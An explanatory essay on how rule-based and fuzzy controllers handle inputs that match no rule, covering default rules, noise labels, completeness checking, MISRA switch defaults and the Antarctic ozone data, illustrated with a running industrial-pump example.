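# What rule-based controllers do when no rule applies: noise labels, unknown labels and silent misclassification

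## How a rule-based controller works, and what it does when no rule matches

A rule-based controller is a program that runs a machine by comparing the current situation with a list of if-then rules. Engineers write the list by hand, or a learning program extracts it from data. These controllers operate pumps, valves and mobile robots, and similar programs make routine business decisions. Much of their appeal is that a person can read the list and work out what the machine will do.

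When no rule covers a situation, the machine still does something, planned or not, because its motor is either turning or stopped. Many controllers label the odd reading as noise, meaning a disturbance with no information to act on, and continue as before. This is often right, but sometimes the reading is the first sign of a real fault, and the noise label hides it.

### Rules, matching and the control cycle

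A rule joins a condition to a conclusion. *Fuzzy expert system for the process of collecting and purifying acidic water* (2026) gives roughly this example: "If the pressure is high, open the valve." The conclusion can be an action, as here, or a class such as "safe" or "faulty".

*RCProb* (Obregon, 2026), a paper on reducing large machine-learning models to short rule lists, defines rules formally. A rule has the form A → y, where y is a class and A is a set of tests that must all hold. Each test compares one input variable with a threshold, such as temperature at most 60 or vibration above 7. The tests in A therefore define a box in the space of possible inputs, and the rule matches any point inside it. A gap is a point outside every rule's box.

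Many controllers sort each measurement into a few named ranges before matching any rules. OMG, the industry body behind the Decision Model and Notation (DMN) standard for decision tables, includes this step in its definition of a decision table, which maps "discretized input values onto discrete output values". If 45 °C and 50 °C are both labelled "normal", every rule treats them the same. The controller then checks the rows of the table for a match. In the version described in Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy*, a rule matches when all of its condition cells agree with the inputs.

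The controller repeatedly reads its sensors, finds the matching rule and carries out that rule's action. Nilsson's *Teleo-Reactive Programs for Agent Control* goes further, describing robot programs that evaluate their conditions continuously, as an electrical circuit would. One of them steers a robot to a chosen spot with an ordered list of three rules. The robot does nothing if it is at the spot, moves forward if it is facing the spot, and otherwise rotates. An action lasts only as long as its condition is the first true one on the list, so if somebody knocks the robot off its heading, it stops moving forward and starts to turn.

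### Ordered lists and unordered sets

Nilsson's three rules form an ordered list. The controller scans from the top, and the first rule that matches determines the output. In an unordered set, each rule applies independently of the others, so an input may match one rule, several, or none.

*Probabilistic Truly Unordered Rule Sets* (Yang and van Leeuwen, 2024) uses flight delays to show how ordering rules changes their meaning. One rule puts the chance of delay at 0.72 when it is winter and snowing. Another puts it at 0.35 for evening departures from a large hub. A flight that leaves a large hub at 18:30 on 20 December, in snow, matches both. If the rules form an ordered list with the snow rule first, the prediction is 0.72. The hub rule then covers evening departures from a large hub except in winter snow, but that exception isn't written in the rule.

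An unordered set needs another way to resolve the conflict. One method in Obregon's paper adds up the probabilities from every matching rule and rescales them, which gives 0.535 for this flight. Yang and van Leeuwen would instead estimate the chance from all flights that satisfy either condition. They also point out that many supposedly unordered methods rank the conflicting rules by accuracy or a similar score, which reintroduces an order that the reader of the rules can't see. The DMN standard's default policy, "unique", avoids the conflict by not allowing any two rules to overlap, as Red Hat describes in a development task for its own rule engine. Red Hat says in the same task that tables in which the first match wins are common but not considered good practice, because they give no clear overview of the decision logic.

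Researchers have written a lot about overlapping rules, but they usually give only a line or two to inputs that match no rule. Yang and van Leeuwen's earlier paper, *Truly Unordered Probabilistic Rule Sets for Multi-class Classification* (2022), sorts inputs by how many rules cover them and how those rules overlap, and sends any input that no rule covers to an "else rule" included in every rule set. This is an example of a default rule, which has no conditions and applies when no other rule does. "Otherwise, rotate" is another. In the flight example, the default rule assigns a 0.15 chance of delay to every flight that the printed rules don't cover.

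A default rule applies when no other rule matches, so every input gets an answer, but the default tests nothing about the input. The 0.15 would apply equally to a clear June morning and to a day when volcanic ash has closed half the region's airports, because no rule tests for ash. When a program learns the rules, the default class is, by Obregon's definition, the majority class among the training records that the other rules left uncovered. That class is a sensible summary of those uncovered records, but it has no particular connection with a new input that the other rules don't cover.

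### A pump with nine cases

Suppose an engineer writes the rules for an industrial pump with two sensors. Temperature counts as normal below 60 °C, warm from 60 to 80, and hot above 80. Vibration counts as low below 3 millimetres per second, medium from 3 to 7, and high above 7. Three ranges for each sensor make nine combinations.

| | Low vibration | Medium vibration | High vibration |
|---|---|---|---|
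| **Normal temperature** | run | run | *no rule: noise, keep running* |
| **Warm** | run | *no rule: noise, keep running* | *no rule: noise, keep running* |
| **Hot** | stop | stop | stop |

Four rules cover six of the cells. Three of them run the pump: normal temperature with low vibration, warm with low, and normal with medium. The fourth stops it when the temperature is hot, whatever the vibration. No two rules overlap, so their order makes no difference. The other three cells are gaps, which means the rule set is not *complete*. The engineer has covered them with a default rule that labels anything else as noise and keeps the pump running. The engineer had in mind noise from someone knocking the casing or from a loose sensor cable.

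For a year this works. Then the plant switches to a new fluid that boils more easily. Bubbles form at the pump's inlet and collapse against the impeller, and the pump begins to shake hard enough to damage its bearings while the temperature stays where it always was. The controller handles the new situation like this:

1. It reads the sensors: 45 °C and 9 millimetres per second. Both readings are accurate.
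2. It sorts them into ranges: normal temperature, high vibration.
3. It tries the rule for normal and low. The temperature fits and the vibration does not.
4. It tries warm and low. Neither part fits.
5. It tries normal and medium. The temperature fits, the vibration does not.
6. It tries hot. The temperature does not fit.
7. No specific rule has matched, so the default rule applies and the reading gets the label "noise".
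8. The action for noise is to keep running. The pump keeps running, and the cycle starts again.

Every component worked as the engineer designed it. The mistake was the conclusion the engineer assigned to the empty cells, at a time when high vibration at normal temperature had only ever come from a knock or a bad cable.

The controller also labels the ten-thousandth reading the same way as the first, because its inputs don't include how long a reading has lasted. A mechanic would easily tell the new vibration, which lasts for days, from a knock, which lasts a fraction of a second. In time the failing bearings may heat the pump. At 60 °C the readings move into the cell for warm temperature and high vibration, which no rule covers either, so the controller still labels them noise. No rule matches until the temperature passes 80 °C, when one stops the pump. By then the damage has been going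 on for as long as the heat took to build up.

### Rules that match by degree

Many industrial controllers use fuzzy rules, which can match partly. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote a standard language for these rules and published the finished version in August 2000 (IEC, 2000). *Programmable Controllers* (IEC, 1997), a committee draft of the standard, defines "warm" by a degree of match that rises in a straight line from 0 at 17.5 degrees to 1 at 20, then falls back to 0 at 22.5. A temperature of 19 is therefore warm to degree 0.6.

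The draft includes a small controller that sets a valve from temperature and pressure. The valve has three positions: drainage (−100), closed (0) and inlet (100). "Cold" falls from 1 at 3 degrees to 0 at 27, and "hot" rises to mirror it. "Low" pressure falls from 1 at 55 to 0 at 95, and "high" mirrors that. There are four rules:

- cold and low pressure: inlet
- cold and high pressure: closed, with a weight of 0.8
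- hot and low pressure: closed
- hot and high pressure: drainage

Take a temperature of 9 and a pressure of 75. The temperature is cold to degree 0.75 and hot to 0.25, and the pressure is low and high to 0.5 each. "And" takes the smaller of the two degrees. The inlet rule therefore matches to 0.5, the first closed rule to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the second closed rule to 0.25, and the drainage rule to 0.25. Where two rules point to the same position the larger figure counts, so closed gets 0.4. The output is the average of the three positions, weighted by these degrees:

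(0.5 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.25 × (−100)) / (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.25) ≈ 22

The valve opens slightly towards the inlet. As the readings change, the degrees change too, and the valve moves smoothly. If neighbouring terms don't overlap, only one rule is active at a time and the output moves in steps, as shown in NI's *Non-Overlapping Input Terms*, a page in the manual for the engineering software LabVIEW.

Matching by degree makes the boundaries of rules gradual, but it can still leave gaps. In the IEC's example, the degrees of cold and hot always add up to 1, so some rule is always at least partly active. But if "warm", as defined above, were the only term for temperature, every rule's degree of match would be zero at 25 degrees, and the average would be zero divided by zero. According to the IEC's draft, the calculation cannot produce a valid output when no rule is active, and the programmer may specify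 a default for that case. According to LabVIEW's manual, this can happen because the terms leave an interval of the input undefined or because the rule base has no rule for some combination of terms.

### What software does in a gap

Programmers have settled on four responses to the missing output, and one library may offer several of them.

The simplest response when no rule matches is to return nothing. CLIPS, a language for writing rule-based programs, keeps an agenda of the rules that currently match, and according to its user's guide, a program stops executing when the agenda is empty. In fuzzylite, a library for fuzzy control, the default output is initially "not a number". A controller that returns nothing can also do so without warning. In *Unexpected behaviour in decision table*, a thread on the forum of the workflow software Flowable, a user had given a table an empty value and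 expected an error. The software raised no error and left the output variable unset. Someone who replied had also expected an error, confirmed the behaviour in tests, and thought the specification was ambiguous on the point.

A controller can also repeat its last output. The IEC's draft has a keyword for this, NC ("no change"), and fuzzylite has a setting called lock-previous. According to fuzzylite's *OutputVariable* page, lock-previous takes precedence over any fixed default. If no rule matches on the first cycle, the controller has no earlier output to repeat, so it uses the fixed default if there is one.

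A controller can also use a fixed default alone. In the IEC's valve example, the default is 0, which closes the valve, and somebody chose it with the valve in mind. MATLAB's fuzzy toolbox instead calculates a value. When no rule fires, it returns the middle of the output range, according to MathWorks' *evalfisOptions* page. In an example from the company's user forum, *No rules fired for Output 1*, one input term covers values below −0.25 and another covers values above 0.25. An input of 0 belongs to neither, so the program returns 2.3873, the middle of an output range that runs from about −4.77 to 9.55. Declaring a wider range could have changed this output without any change to the rules. Sam Chak, replying to another user on the same forum in March 2025, called the mid-range value "obviously undesirable" and advised covering the whole input range with terms.

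The last response is to raise an error. Rao (2016), in *Error in Fuzzy control system*, posted an example from scikit-fuzzy, a fuzzy-logic library for Python. With inputs of −10 and 0, the program halted with the message that it could not calculate an output, "likely because the system is too sparse". MATLAB can also be set to raise an error. By default it outputs the mid-range value with a warning, and a third setting outputs that value with no message. An error is hard to overlook when testing at a desk. On a running machine, the outcome depends on how the machine responds when its control program halts, which may be anything from a clean shutdown to a motor that stays on.

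Several of these responses would keep the pump running with its new fluid. The last output was "run", and so is the engineer's fixed default, so the pump runs whether the controller repeats the one or falls back on the other. It also runs if the program returns nothing and the motor's switch stays where the last command left it. A fixed default of "stop" would have saved the bearings, but it would also have shut the plant down at every knock on the casing.

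### How repeating the last output adds a memory

Holding the last value avoids a sudden move, which makes it seem the most cautious of the four options, but it is the only one that can make the controller hysteretic. A hysteretic controller's response depends on the path by which the input arrived as well as on the input itself. A fuzzy controller normally has no internal dynamics, according to *I/O Characteristics of Fuzzy Controllers*, a page of LabVIEW documentation, so the same reading always gives the same response and one graph of output against input describes the controller completely. NI, LabVIEW's maker, suggests leaving the output unchanged as one way to deal with a gap in the rules, but warns that this can cause hysteresis.

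In the example from the MathWorks forum, the rules give an output of 0 for inputs below −0.25 and about 4.77 for inputs above 0.25. Suppose the controller repeats its last output in the gap between them. If the input rises slowly from −1, the output stays at 0 until the input passes 0.25, then jumps to 4.77. If the input then falls from 1, the output stays at 4.77 until the input drops below −0.25. At an input of exactly 0, the controller therefore gives 0 on the way up and 4.77 on the way down. The mid-range default would give 2.3873 both times.

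The pump would show the same effect if its controller held the last output. If vibration rises from medium to high at normal temperature, the last output was run, so the pump keeps running. But if the controller has just stopped the pump for heat, a neighbouring machine may keep the pipework shaking while the pump cools. The temperature then falls from hot to warm to normal while vibration stays high, and the output remains stop throughout. The same reading, normal temperature with high vibration, has led to both actions. An investigator who later feeds that reading into the controller can't reliably tell what it did on the day without also replaying the earlier readings.

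Hysteresis can be useful. Nilsson assumes some in the robots' conditions, to keep the robots from switching back and forth around a threshold. The designer chose that hysteresis deliberately, presumably with a width in mind. When a gap in the rules causes hysteresis, it is unplanned and as wide as the gap.

### The label and the action

The pump's default rule gave the reading a label, "noise", and set a fallback action, which is what the controller physically does when no rule matches. Here, the fallback action was to keep the pump running. The label and the action are independent. The controller could label the reading "noise" and stop the pump, or it could report "unknown", meaning only that it has no rule for the input, and keep the pump running while someone investigates.

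Software often gives the same output when the rules produce zero and when no rule applies. The LabVIEW function documented in NI's *FL Fuzzy Controller (MISO) VI* returns zero in both cases, and a motor that receives the number behaves identically. The function therefore has a second output, a true-or-false flag called "rule-invoked value?", which is false when no rule was active, meaning that the rule base is incomplete. If the programmer doesn't connect the flag to anything, the controller's output won't show when a rule is missing.

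Keeping classification separate from action also lets people change one without changing the other. Obregon notes that when rules carry probabilities and the consequences of a mistake change, the user can move the threshold for acting without changing the rules. A lender can set its own cutoff for refusing a loan without altering the estimated chance of default. Similarly, the operators of two plants, one with a spare pump and one without, could both treat a reading as unknown but choose different fallback actions.

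Changing only the pump's label from "noise" to "unknown" would not have shortened the time its bearings shook unless somebody read the log and acted on it. If only the action had changed, the pump would have stopped in time, but the log would still have recorded "noise", and a mechanic who trusted it would have checked the cable, found nothing wrong, and switched the pump back on.

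## Whether a rule set can cover every situation

The pump's three gaps are easy to see because its whole rule set fits in a nine-cell table. An engineer could decide what to do in each empty cell, and the noise default would then never be used. Whether this works for a bigger controller depends on how many cells its table has and whether the table includes everything that matters.

A rule set is complete if every combination of the listed inputs matches at least one rule. This includes combinations the designer thinks will never happen, but not conditions the controller doesn't measure. A complete rule set can still be wrong. For example, a rule set that ran the pump in all nine cells would be complete, but it would run the pump even when the pump was overheating.

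### Counting the combinations

Multiplying the number of levels of each input gives the number of possible combinations, so n inputs with k levels each have kⁿ. NI's example of a fuzzy controller steers a vehicle using its position, which has five terms, and its orientation, which has seven, so a complete rule base has 5 × 7 = 35 rules. With three levels per sensor, ten sensors give 59,049 combinations and twenty give about 3.5 billion. An engineer who decided the output for one combination a minute, day and night, would need 41 days for ten sensors and roughly 6,600 years for twenty.

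A rule that ignores some inputs covers many cells at once, so a rule set does not need one rule per cell. The pump's "hot" rule covers three. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) wrote eight rules for a program that grades chatbot answers, to produce training data about when a language model should refuse a request. The program is a labeller, not a controller, but it is small enough to check exhaustively. Its inputs are a topic with ten possible values and nine yes-or-no attributes, which makes 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 combinations. They checked them all and found 476 that no rule covers.

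Working through the eight rules shows that 384 of those 476 involve topics, such as gambling, that are close to a sensitive subject but fit none of the named categories. The other 92 involve a sensitive topic, but the request neither asks how to do something nor mentions study, history or fiction. An ordinary question such as "What is a nerve agent?" would be among these 92.

The number of empty cells poorly predicts how often real inputs fall into them. Lyu and Rahmani found that only five of 481 pairs of answers included one that no rule covered, but they had drawn the pairs from those that an earlier version of their labels could already rank.

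For controllers with many inputs, NI suggests cascading small rule bases, so that the output of one becomes an input to the next. A single complete table for four inputs with five terms each would need 625 rules. If two rule bases each combine a pair of inputs into a five-term summary, and a third combines the summaries, the total is 75 rules. However, two situations with the same summaries then get the same action, even if their original readings require different ones.

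### Finding gaps without listing every combination

A computer can look for gaps without visiting each cell. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, show that one call to a satisfiability solver is enough to find out whether a default rule can ever apply. Such a solver either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that there are none. The formula here describes an input that fails every specific rule. For the pump it is:

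not (normal and low) and not (warm and low) and not (normal and medium) and not hot

The last part leaves only normal and warm temperatures. If the temperature is normal, the formula excludes low and medium vibration, so vibration must be high. If it is warm, the formula excludes only low vibration, so medium and high both remain. These combinations are the three gaps. A solver returns one solution at a time, so the engineer adds a condition to the formula that excludes that solution and runs the solver again until no solution is left. Solvers can often check rule sets with far too many combinations to list, though some formulas are still too hard in practice.

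Some of the solver's solutions may be impossible in the real world. Siala and colleagues let the user add background constraints, for example that an unemployed person can't have a salary above 50,000. They note that a user may miss some constraints, and the solver can then report a gap that never occurs. A false constraint seems worse to me than a missing one, because it hides gaps that do occur.

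Suppose the pump's engineer had believed that high vibration never occurs at normal temperature, and had added that as a constraint. The solver would then have dropped this combination from its list of gaps, even though the new fluid later produced it.

Rules that refer to earlier readings are harder to check. In *Completeness and Consistency of Tabular Requirements*, Menghi, Balai and colleagues (2024) give a made-up table for a car's speed controller whose three rows cover throttle above zero, previous speed exactly 160 km/h, and throttle below zero. No row applies when the throttle is exactly zero and the previous speed was not 160 km/h. That gap is easy to see, but in general the checker has to reason about whole sequences of readings, and Menghi and colleagues show that no procedure can decide completeness for every table of this kind. Their tool still checked the completeness of all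 160 tables in their benchmark, with a time limit of two hours. To tell a knock from days of shaking, the pump would need rules that refer to earlier readings.

### The requirements of a collision-avoidance system

The best-known completeness check on a real safety system is Mats Heimdahl and Nancy Leveson's 1996 analysis of TCAS II, a system that detects nearby aircraft and directs its own aircraft to take evasive action if a collision is imminent. Its requirements, a little over 400 pages long, put each nearby aircraft in one of several states, such as "proximate traffic" or "threat", and give a condition for every move between states.

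Czerny and Heimdahl restate the method in *Automated Integrative Analysis of State-Based Requirements*. To check completeness, the analyst joins the conditions on all the moves out of a state with "or". Any input that makes the result false is a gap. To check consistency, the analyst joins two of the conditions with "and". The result must never be true, because the requirements would then demand two responses at once.

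*On the analysis needs when verifying state-based software requirements*, a later experience report, describes the original approach as largely successful but prone to many false reports. The tool treated each elementary test as a true-or-false symbol and ignored its meaning, so it could report a problem that arises only if x − y is greater than 1,200 and x is at most 1,200 + y, which can't happen.

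Czerny and Heimdahl checked the consistency of two TCAS II conditions, one that downgrades a nearby aircraft to ordinary traffic and one that upgrades it to a threat. The tool they used reported over four million potential conflicts, all of which disappeared once they added one missing fact linking an input about altitude reporting to the state that records it. A theorem prover, which reasons about what the tests mean, had run on the same problem for over a day before they stopped it. With the added fact, it finished in under 45 seconds.

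In nine other pairs of conditions, the remaining conflicts still looked real when the researchers inspected them by hand. The maintainers of the requirements then explained that a move out of a higher-level state takes precedence over a move out of a lower-level one, so the conflicts couldn't arise. These were consistency checks, but a missing fact can also produce false gaps. Whoever sorts through a list of thousands can easily miss a real one.

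### Where unseen situations come from

A rule set can meet a situation that its designer never considered because of a missing combination, an out-of-range value or an unlisted variable.

Warm temperature and medium vibration are both on the engineer's list of levels, but no rule covers them together. A completeness check finds every missing combination like this.

A broken wire might make the temperature sensor send an out-of-range value such as −999. The pump's "normal" range is anything below 60 °C, so −999 counts as normal and, with low vibration, matches a rule that keeps the pump running. A check can find this problem too, but only if the engineer's description of the input covers everything the sensor can send. Adding a fourth level, "invalid", to each sensor would give sixteen cells. The same four rules would cover seven of them, and the check would report the other nine as gaps.

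A list of tests that seems complete can still miss a value. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) advises C programmers to end a chain of if-statements with a final "else" or to cover every possibility mathematically. Its example tests whether x is above zero, below zero or equal to zero. These tests cover every whole number, but a floating-point variable can also hold "not a number", fuzzylite's initial default, which fails all three.

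The pump's fluid is an unlisted variable, and a completeness check on the rules can't find it because the check covers only combinations of temperature and vibration. If the right action at the same two readings is "run" for one fluid and "stop" for another, even a complete rule set based on those readings can't be right for both. Czerny and Heimdahl similarly say of false reports that, in general, no analysis technique can make up for facts about the environment that nobody put into the model.

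The bubbles in the new fluid raised the vibration, so the unlisted variable happened to move the readings into a gap in the rules. Suppose the fluid had slowly dissolved the pump's seals instead. The readings would have stayed at normal temperature and low vibration, the rule for that cell would have matched, and the pump would have run until it leaked. This is a wrong match, in which a new situation satisfies an old rule whose conclusion is wrong for it. NI's flag for missing rules would not have been raised, since a rule was active throughout. Similarly, in the flight example, an evening departure from a large hub on the day of the volcanic ash matches the hub rule and gets a 0.35 chance of delay.

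Filling gaps makes wrong matches more common, because every new situation matches some rule in a complete rule set. If the engineer had filled the cell for normal temperature and high vibration with "run", because only knocks had ever caused that reading, the shaking pump would have matched an ordinary rule. The bearings would still have failed, and the log would not have contained the word "noise".

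### How a default rule passes the check

The quickest way to make a rule set complete is to add a default rule. Every input matches it, so a solver searching for an input that matches no rule will find none. This works for any rule set, even an empty one. The pump's rules pass the check once the noise default is counted as a rule, but the engineer still knows no more about a cool, shaking pump.

A useful check therefore leaves out the default. The formula from Siala and colleagues negates only the specific rules. NI requires a default for an incomplete rule base but likewise doesn't treat the default as completing it.

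Programmers have the same problem with the switch statement in C and C++, which compares a variable with a list of values. A default label marks the code to run when no value matches. In a forum thread, cgpzs (2025), in *9.4.2*, described a program that handles two values, A and B, and returns 0 by default. Somebody later adds a third value, C, in a distant part of the code. The program then returns 0 for C, and the compiler doesn't warn that nothing handles C, as it could have done without the default. For this reason, the LLVM compiler project tells its programmers not to put a default label in a switch that already covers every named value.

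### The case for requiring a default

The Motor Industry Software Reliability Association (MISRA) takes the opposite position in its C guidelines, which are widely used in vehicles and other embedded systems. Rule 16.4 requires every switch statement to have a default label, and SciTools' *MISRA C 2025* lists the rule as still required in the 2025 edition.

MathWorks' *MISRA C:2012 Rule 16.4* justifies the rule by explaining that even when a switch covers all valid values, its input is not guaranteed to be one of them. A memory fault can change a stored number, or another part of the program can convert an arbitrary number into what should be a colour. In one of MathWorks' examples, a function turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red, and its default returns "error". In another, the default sets an error flag. If the default needs no action, the programmer should write a comment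 explaining why.

These defaults signal to the rest of the program that something has gone wrong, whereas a returned 0 may look like a normal answer. A default that reports an error would also have caught cgpzs's forgotten value C, but only once the program was running. cgpzs complained that the compiler could have caught it earlier. That complaint was about a separate rule, 9.4.2 in MISRA's 2023 guidelines for C++, which also requires a default in every switch statement. MISRA replied in June 2025 that it had weighed both risks when drafting that rule and had made a note to revisit the discussion.

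Programmers can partly avoid the choice. The GCC compiler has an option, quoted in the mailing-list thread *switch/default -- enum, want compiler error*, that warns about missing cases even when there is a default label. The default then catches impossible values at run time, and the compiler still checks for forgotten cases. cgpzs objects that the option also warns programmers who leave cases to the default on purpose, who must then list every unwanted value or suppress the warning.

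For a controller, listing them may be worth the effort. If the pump's engineer had made a decision for each of the nine cells, only invalid readings would have reached the default, which could then have reported a sensor fault.

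## Why unmatched inputs are labelled as noise

The pump's engineer labelled every unmatched reading "noise", which implies that something briefly disturbed the sensor and that the pump was fine. The engineer chose this explanation before anyone had seen the readings, and at least three others can fit the same data.

### Four explanations for one reading

Suppose the controller reads 45 °C and 9 millimetres per second, a combination no rule covers. Somebody may have knocked the casing. A knock like that is a disturbance. The shaking is real, but it ends within a fraction of a second and nobody needs to do anything.

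The plant may instead be flushing its pipes, which happens once a year and always makes the pump shake for an hour. This is a rare case of a known condition. Any mechanic at the plant could explain it, and the engineer would have written a rule for it if anyone had mentioned it.

When a pump's vibration reading matches no rule, the cause may be a sensor fault, such as a loose cable that gives a false reading when the pump isn't shaking at all. Or the plant may have switched to a fluid that boils at the pump's inlet, which is a novelty, a real condition that was absent when the engineer wrote the rules.

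The right response differs in each case. The knock needs no response, and the flushing needs whatever the plant normally does on that day. The cable needs repair, and until then the controller can't detect real vibration. Somebody needs to investigate the new fluid. The engineer used "noise" for both knocks and loose cables, although only knocks end by themselves.

The label "noise" is a claim about what caused a reading. It is true of the knock and false of the new fluid, but the controller cannot distinguish the two because it has established only that no rule matched. The evidence for the label comes from the engineer's past experience with such readings. The label "unknown" is true in all four cases because it means only that the controller could not identify the cause, but it gives the mechanic no hint about where to look.

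People who write rule-learning programs use "noise" in another sense. Cohen (1997), in the patent application *Rule induction on large noisy data sets*, calls a data set noisy if the rules drawn from it can only be probably correct. This noise is a property of the records used to make the rules, so a program that copes well with it may still be unable to recognise a new input as a disturbance.

### The ozone readings over Antarctica

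A well-known story about satellite data seems to show a noise label hiding a hazard. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime fall in ozone above their station at Halley Bay. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978, so people asked why NASA had not reported the fall first. Tan, Steinbach and Kumar (2004) give the usual answer in *Introduction to Data Mining*, that a computer program treated the low values as outliers "and discarded" them. Smyth writes in *Finding the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the story often serves as a cautionary tale about unusual observations.

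The story is partly wrong. Gavin (2017) admits in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* to having told it repeatedly before looking for a reference and finding that the facts were different. Two members of the NASA team, Bhartia and McPeters (2018), give the fullest correction in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*.

NASA's program only processed data and was not a controller, but it faced a similar problem. It inferred the amount of ozone from ultraviolet light using 21 standard profiles of how ozone might be distributed by height. The totals in these profiles ran from 200 to 650 Dobson units. One unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure. The program could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. Gavin puts the lower limit at 180 units.

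Processing ran about nine months behind the satellite, so the team processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984 (August, in Gavin's account). The program then flagged a large share of the Antarctic data. Bhartia and McPeters write that the team found the problem within hours and analysed it within days. The team first suspected the instrument, which was built to last one year and was in its fifth when it took the readings, but soon ruled that out.

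Next, the team compared the satellite's readings with ground measurements. The South Pole station had reported a normal amount of ozone, about twice what the satellite showed. The station's figures were wrong, apparently because somebody had read the wrong channels on its instrument, but the South Pole group did not report the error until 1986. The mistaken readings aroused less suspicion than the correct ones because they looked normal.

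The station's data for October 1984 finally agreed with the satellite's. In December 1984, five months before the British paper appeared, the team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague. Pawan Bhartia recalled in an interview with Hansen that the team by then had a "high degree of confidence" that the hole was real (*Discovering the ozone hole*, 2012).

Farman gave a different account in an oral-history interview, which a reader quotes below Gavin's article. He said that the software had flagged something like 70% of the October data "but no-one was looking at it". Farman was not at NASA, and Bhartia and McPeters are defending their own team's work, so neither account is neutral. The summary from December 1984 is stronger evidence than anyone's memory, and it shows that NASA's scientists had studied the flagged data before the British paper came out. Farman also said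 that "at least they didn't delete it", so the two sides agree that NASA kept the readings.

Gavin blames the delay mostly on poor communication. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellite data could confirm low values at Halley Bay, but the letter went to a centre in Virginia that did not handle the satellite. There is no record that anyone there passed it on to the team in Maryland that did.

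The flag was closer to an unknown label than to a noise label. It marked readings that the program could not process reliably, but it did not identify the cause, so the team could consider a sensor fault first and a novelty later. The readings could also plausibly have been rare cases. Satellites had occasionally recorded values near 200 units over Antarctica since 1970, so Bhartia and McPeters say that the low values Shanklin reported were not surprising by themselves. The decline over the years was surprising, and no limit on single readings could have detected it.

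Once the team believed the readings, it gave the program extra profiles, extrapolated from those for 200 and 250 units, so that the program could process low values too. If the program had deleted the readings as noise, the team could not have reprocessed them.

### What a default rule saves

Defaults have good uses unrelated to noise. *Improving the Performance of a Pittsburgh Learning Classifier System Using a Default Rule* (Bacardit, Goldberg and Butz, 2007) illustrates one with the 11-bit multiplexer, a standard test problem for rule learners. Three of the bits form an address from 0 to 7, which selects one of the other eight bits. The correct answer is the value of the selected bit.

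Without a default, this takes 16 rules, two for each address. One gives 0 when the chosen bit is 0, and the other gives 1 when it is 1. With a default, it takes nine, because eight rules cover the cases where the answer is 0 and the ninth gives 1 for everything else. The saving approaches half as the problem grows. With six address bits and 64 other bits, the count falls from 128 rules to 65.

This default is always right because the eight specific rules cover every input whose answer is 0, so the answer to any remaining input must be 1. Anybody could check this by writing out the eight missing rules. The pump's default has the same form, but it could not be checked this way because nobody had worked out what the empty cells meant.

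Bacardit and colleagues expect that with a shorter list, a learning program will have fewer rules to search for and be less likely to fit chance patterns in its training data. People also find a general rule with exceptions easy to understand. *XCS-DH*, a paper on learning such rules, gives the example that all dogs are friendly except the neighbour's.

On real data the saving is less clear. Bacardit and colleagues tried their program on 15 data sets, first without requiring a default, then requiring it to use the most common class as the default. Average accuracy on test records rose slightly, from 78.8% to 79.5%, but the average number of rules also rose, from 5.3 to 6.5. The comparison understates the benefit of a default, because the program often produced one even when it didn't have to.

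### How RIPPER chooses its default

A learning program has to choose a class for its default rule. *Fast Effective Rule Induction* (Cohen, 1995) introduced RIPPER, a widely used rule learner that chooses the most frequent class. The patent application describes the procedure, which starts by sorting the classes from rarest to most common.

Suppose a log of 1,000 pump records contains 20 labelled "stop", 80 labelled "slow down" and 900 labelled "run". RIPPER first learns rules that separate the 20 "stop" records from the other 980. It removes every record those rules cover, then learns rules that separate "slow down" from "run". Only "run" is left, so it becomes the default. RIPPER never learns a rule describing when it is safe to run the pump, so the controller chooses "run" whenever no "stop" or "slow down" rule applies.

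"Run" is a sensible guess for more records from the same log, but Hühn and Hüllermeier object in *FURIA* that using a default class treats the classes unequally and systematically biases predictions towards the default. Their program has no default class and stretches existing rules until one fits the input.

Two details of RIPPER make the bias matter more for a controller, and the first is how it handles rare failures. RIPPER scores a rule set by the number of bits needed to encode the rules and the records they misclassify, and it deletes any rule whose removal lowers this total. If two of the 20 "stop" records came from a failure unlike the rest, a rule for them might take more bits than listing them as exceptions. RIPPER would then drop the rule and could classify both records as "run".

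In Cohen's design, any test on a missing value fails. If the controller follows the same convention and the temperature sensor stops reporting, no rule that tests temperature can match. An overheating pump that would have matched a "stop" rule may then get the default instead and keep running.

### How much the choice of class matters

The choice of default class can change accuracy by several percentage points. Bacardit and colleagues tested this on the Glass data, which has 214 samples of glass in six classes. They ran their learning program 1,000 times without specifying whether to use a default class, and 736 of the runs produced one. They then grouped those runs by default class.

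| Default class | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.45 |
| 2 (most common) | 67.76 |
| 3 | 59.40 |
| 4 (least common) | 66.18 |
| 5 | 67.66 |
| 6 | 64.48 |

The best and worst classes are more than eight points apart. Standard deviations within each group were 5.5 to 8.7 points, so the gap between classes 2 and 5 is not meaningful. Class 3 does look like a bad choice. Runs that produced no default averaged 66.27%, which was better than runs with a poor default.

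The most common class was the best default here, as RIPPER's method assumes, but it isn't always. On Ionosphere, a data set with two classes, Bacardit and colleagues got 93.0% accuracy with the rarer class as the default and 90.0% with the more common one. Using the rarer class also reduced the average number of rules from 5.7 to 2.6. Since the specific rules describe whichever class is not the default, the common class was presumably easier to describe. This is a reason to choose a default for its effect on the other rules, regardless of what the unmatched inputs are.

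All these accuracies come from test records whose true class appeared in the training data. The experiments therefore measure how well a default handles rare cases of known conditions, but not how well it handles conditions absent from the training data.

### The argument for a noise default

A noise default goes further than RIPPER's, because it also claims to know why no rule matched. The argument for it has four premises:

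1. Most unmatched inputs are disturbances.
2. Disturbances pass without doing harm.
3. Reacting to a disturbance is costly.
4. The controller records the inputs it ignores, and somebody reviews them.

The engineer concludes that the controller should label unmatched inputs as noise and carry on. If all four premises hold, most of these inputs are harmless and can be ignored without loss, and the review catches the few hazardous ones.

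"Most" is too vague to decide the matter, but the comparison behind it is simple. Let p be the share of unmatched inputs that are real hazards. A loose cable counts as a hazard if leaving it loose could hide a real failure. Let M be the loss from missing a hazard, meaning the damage a reaction would have prevented, and let F be the loss from a false reaction.

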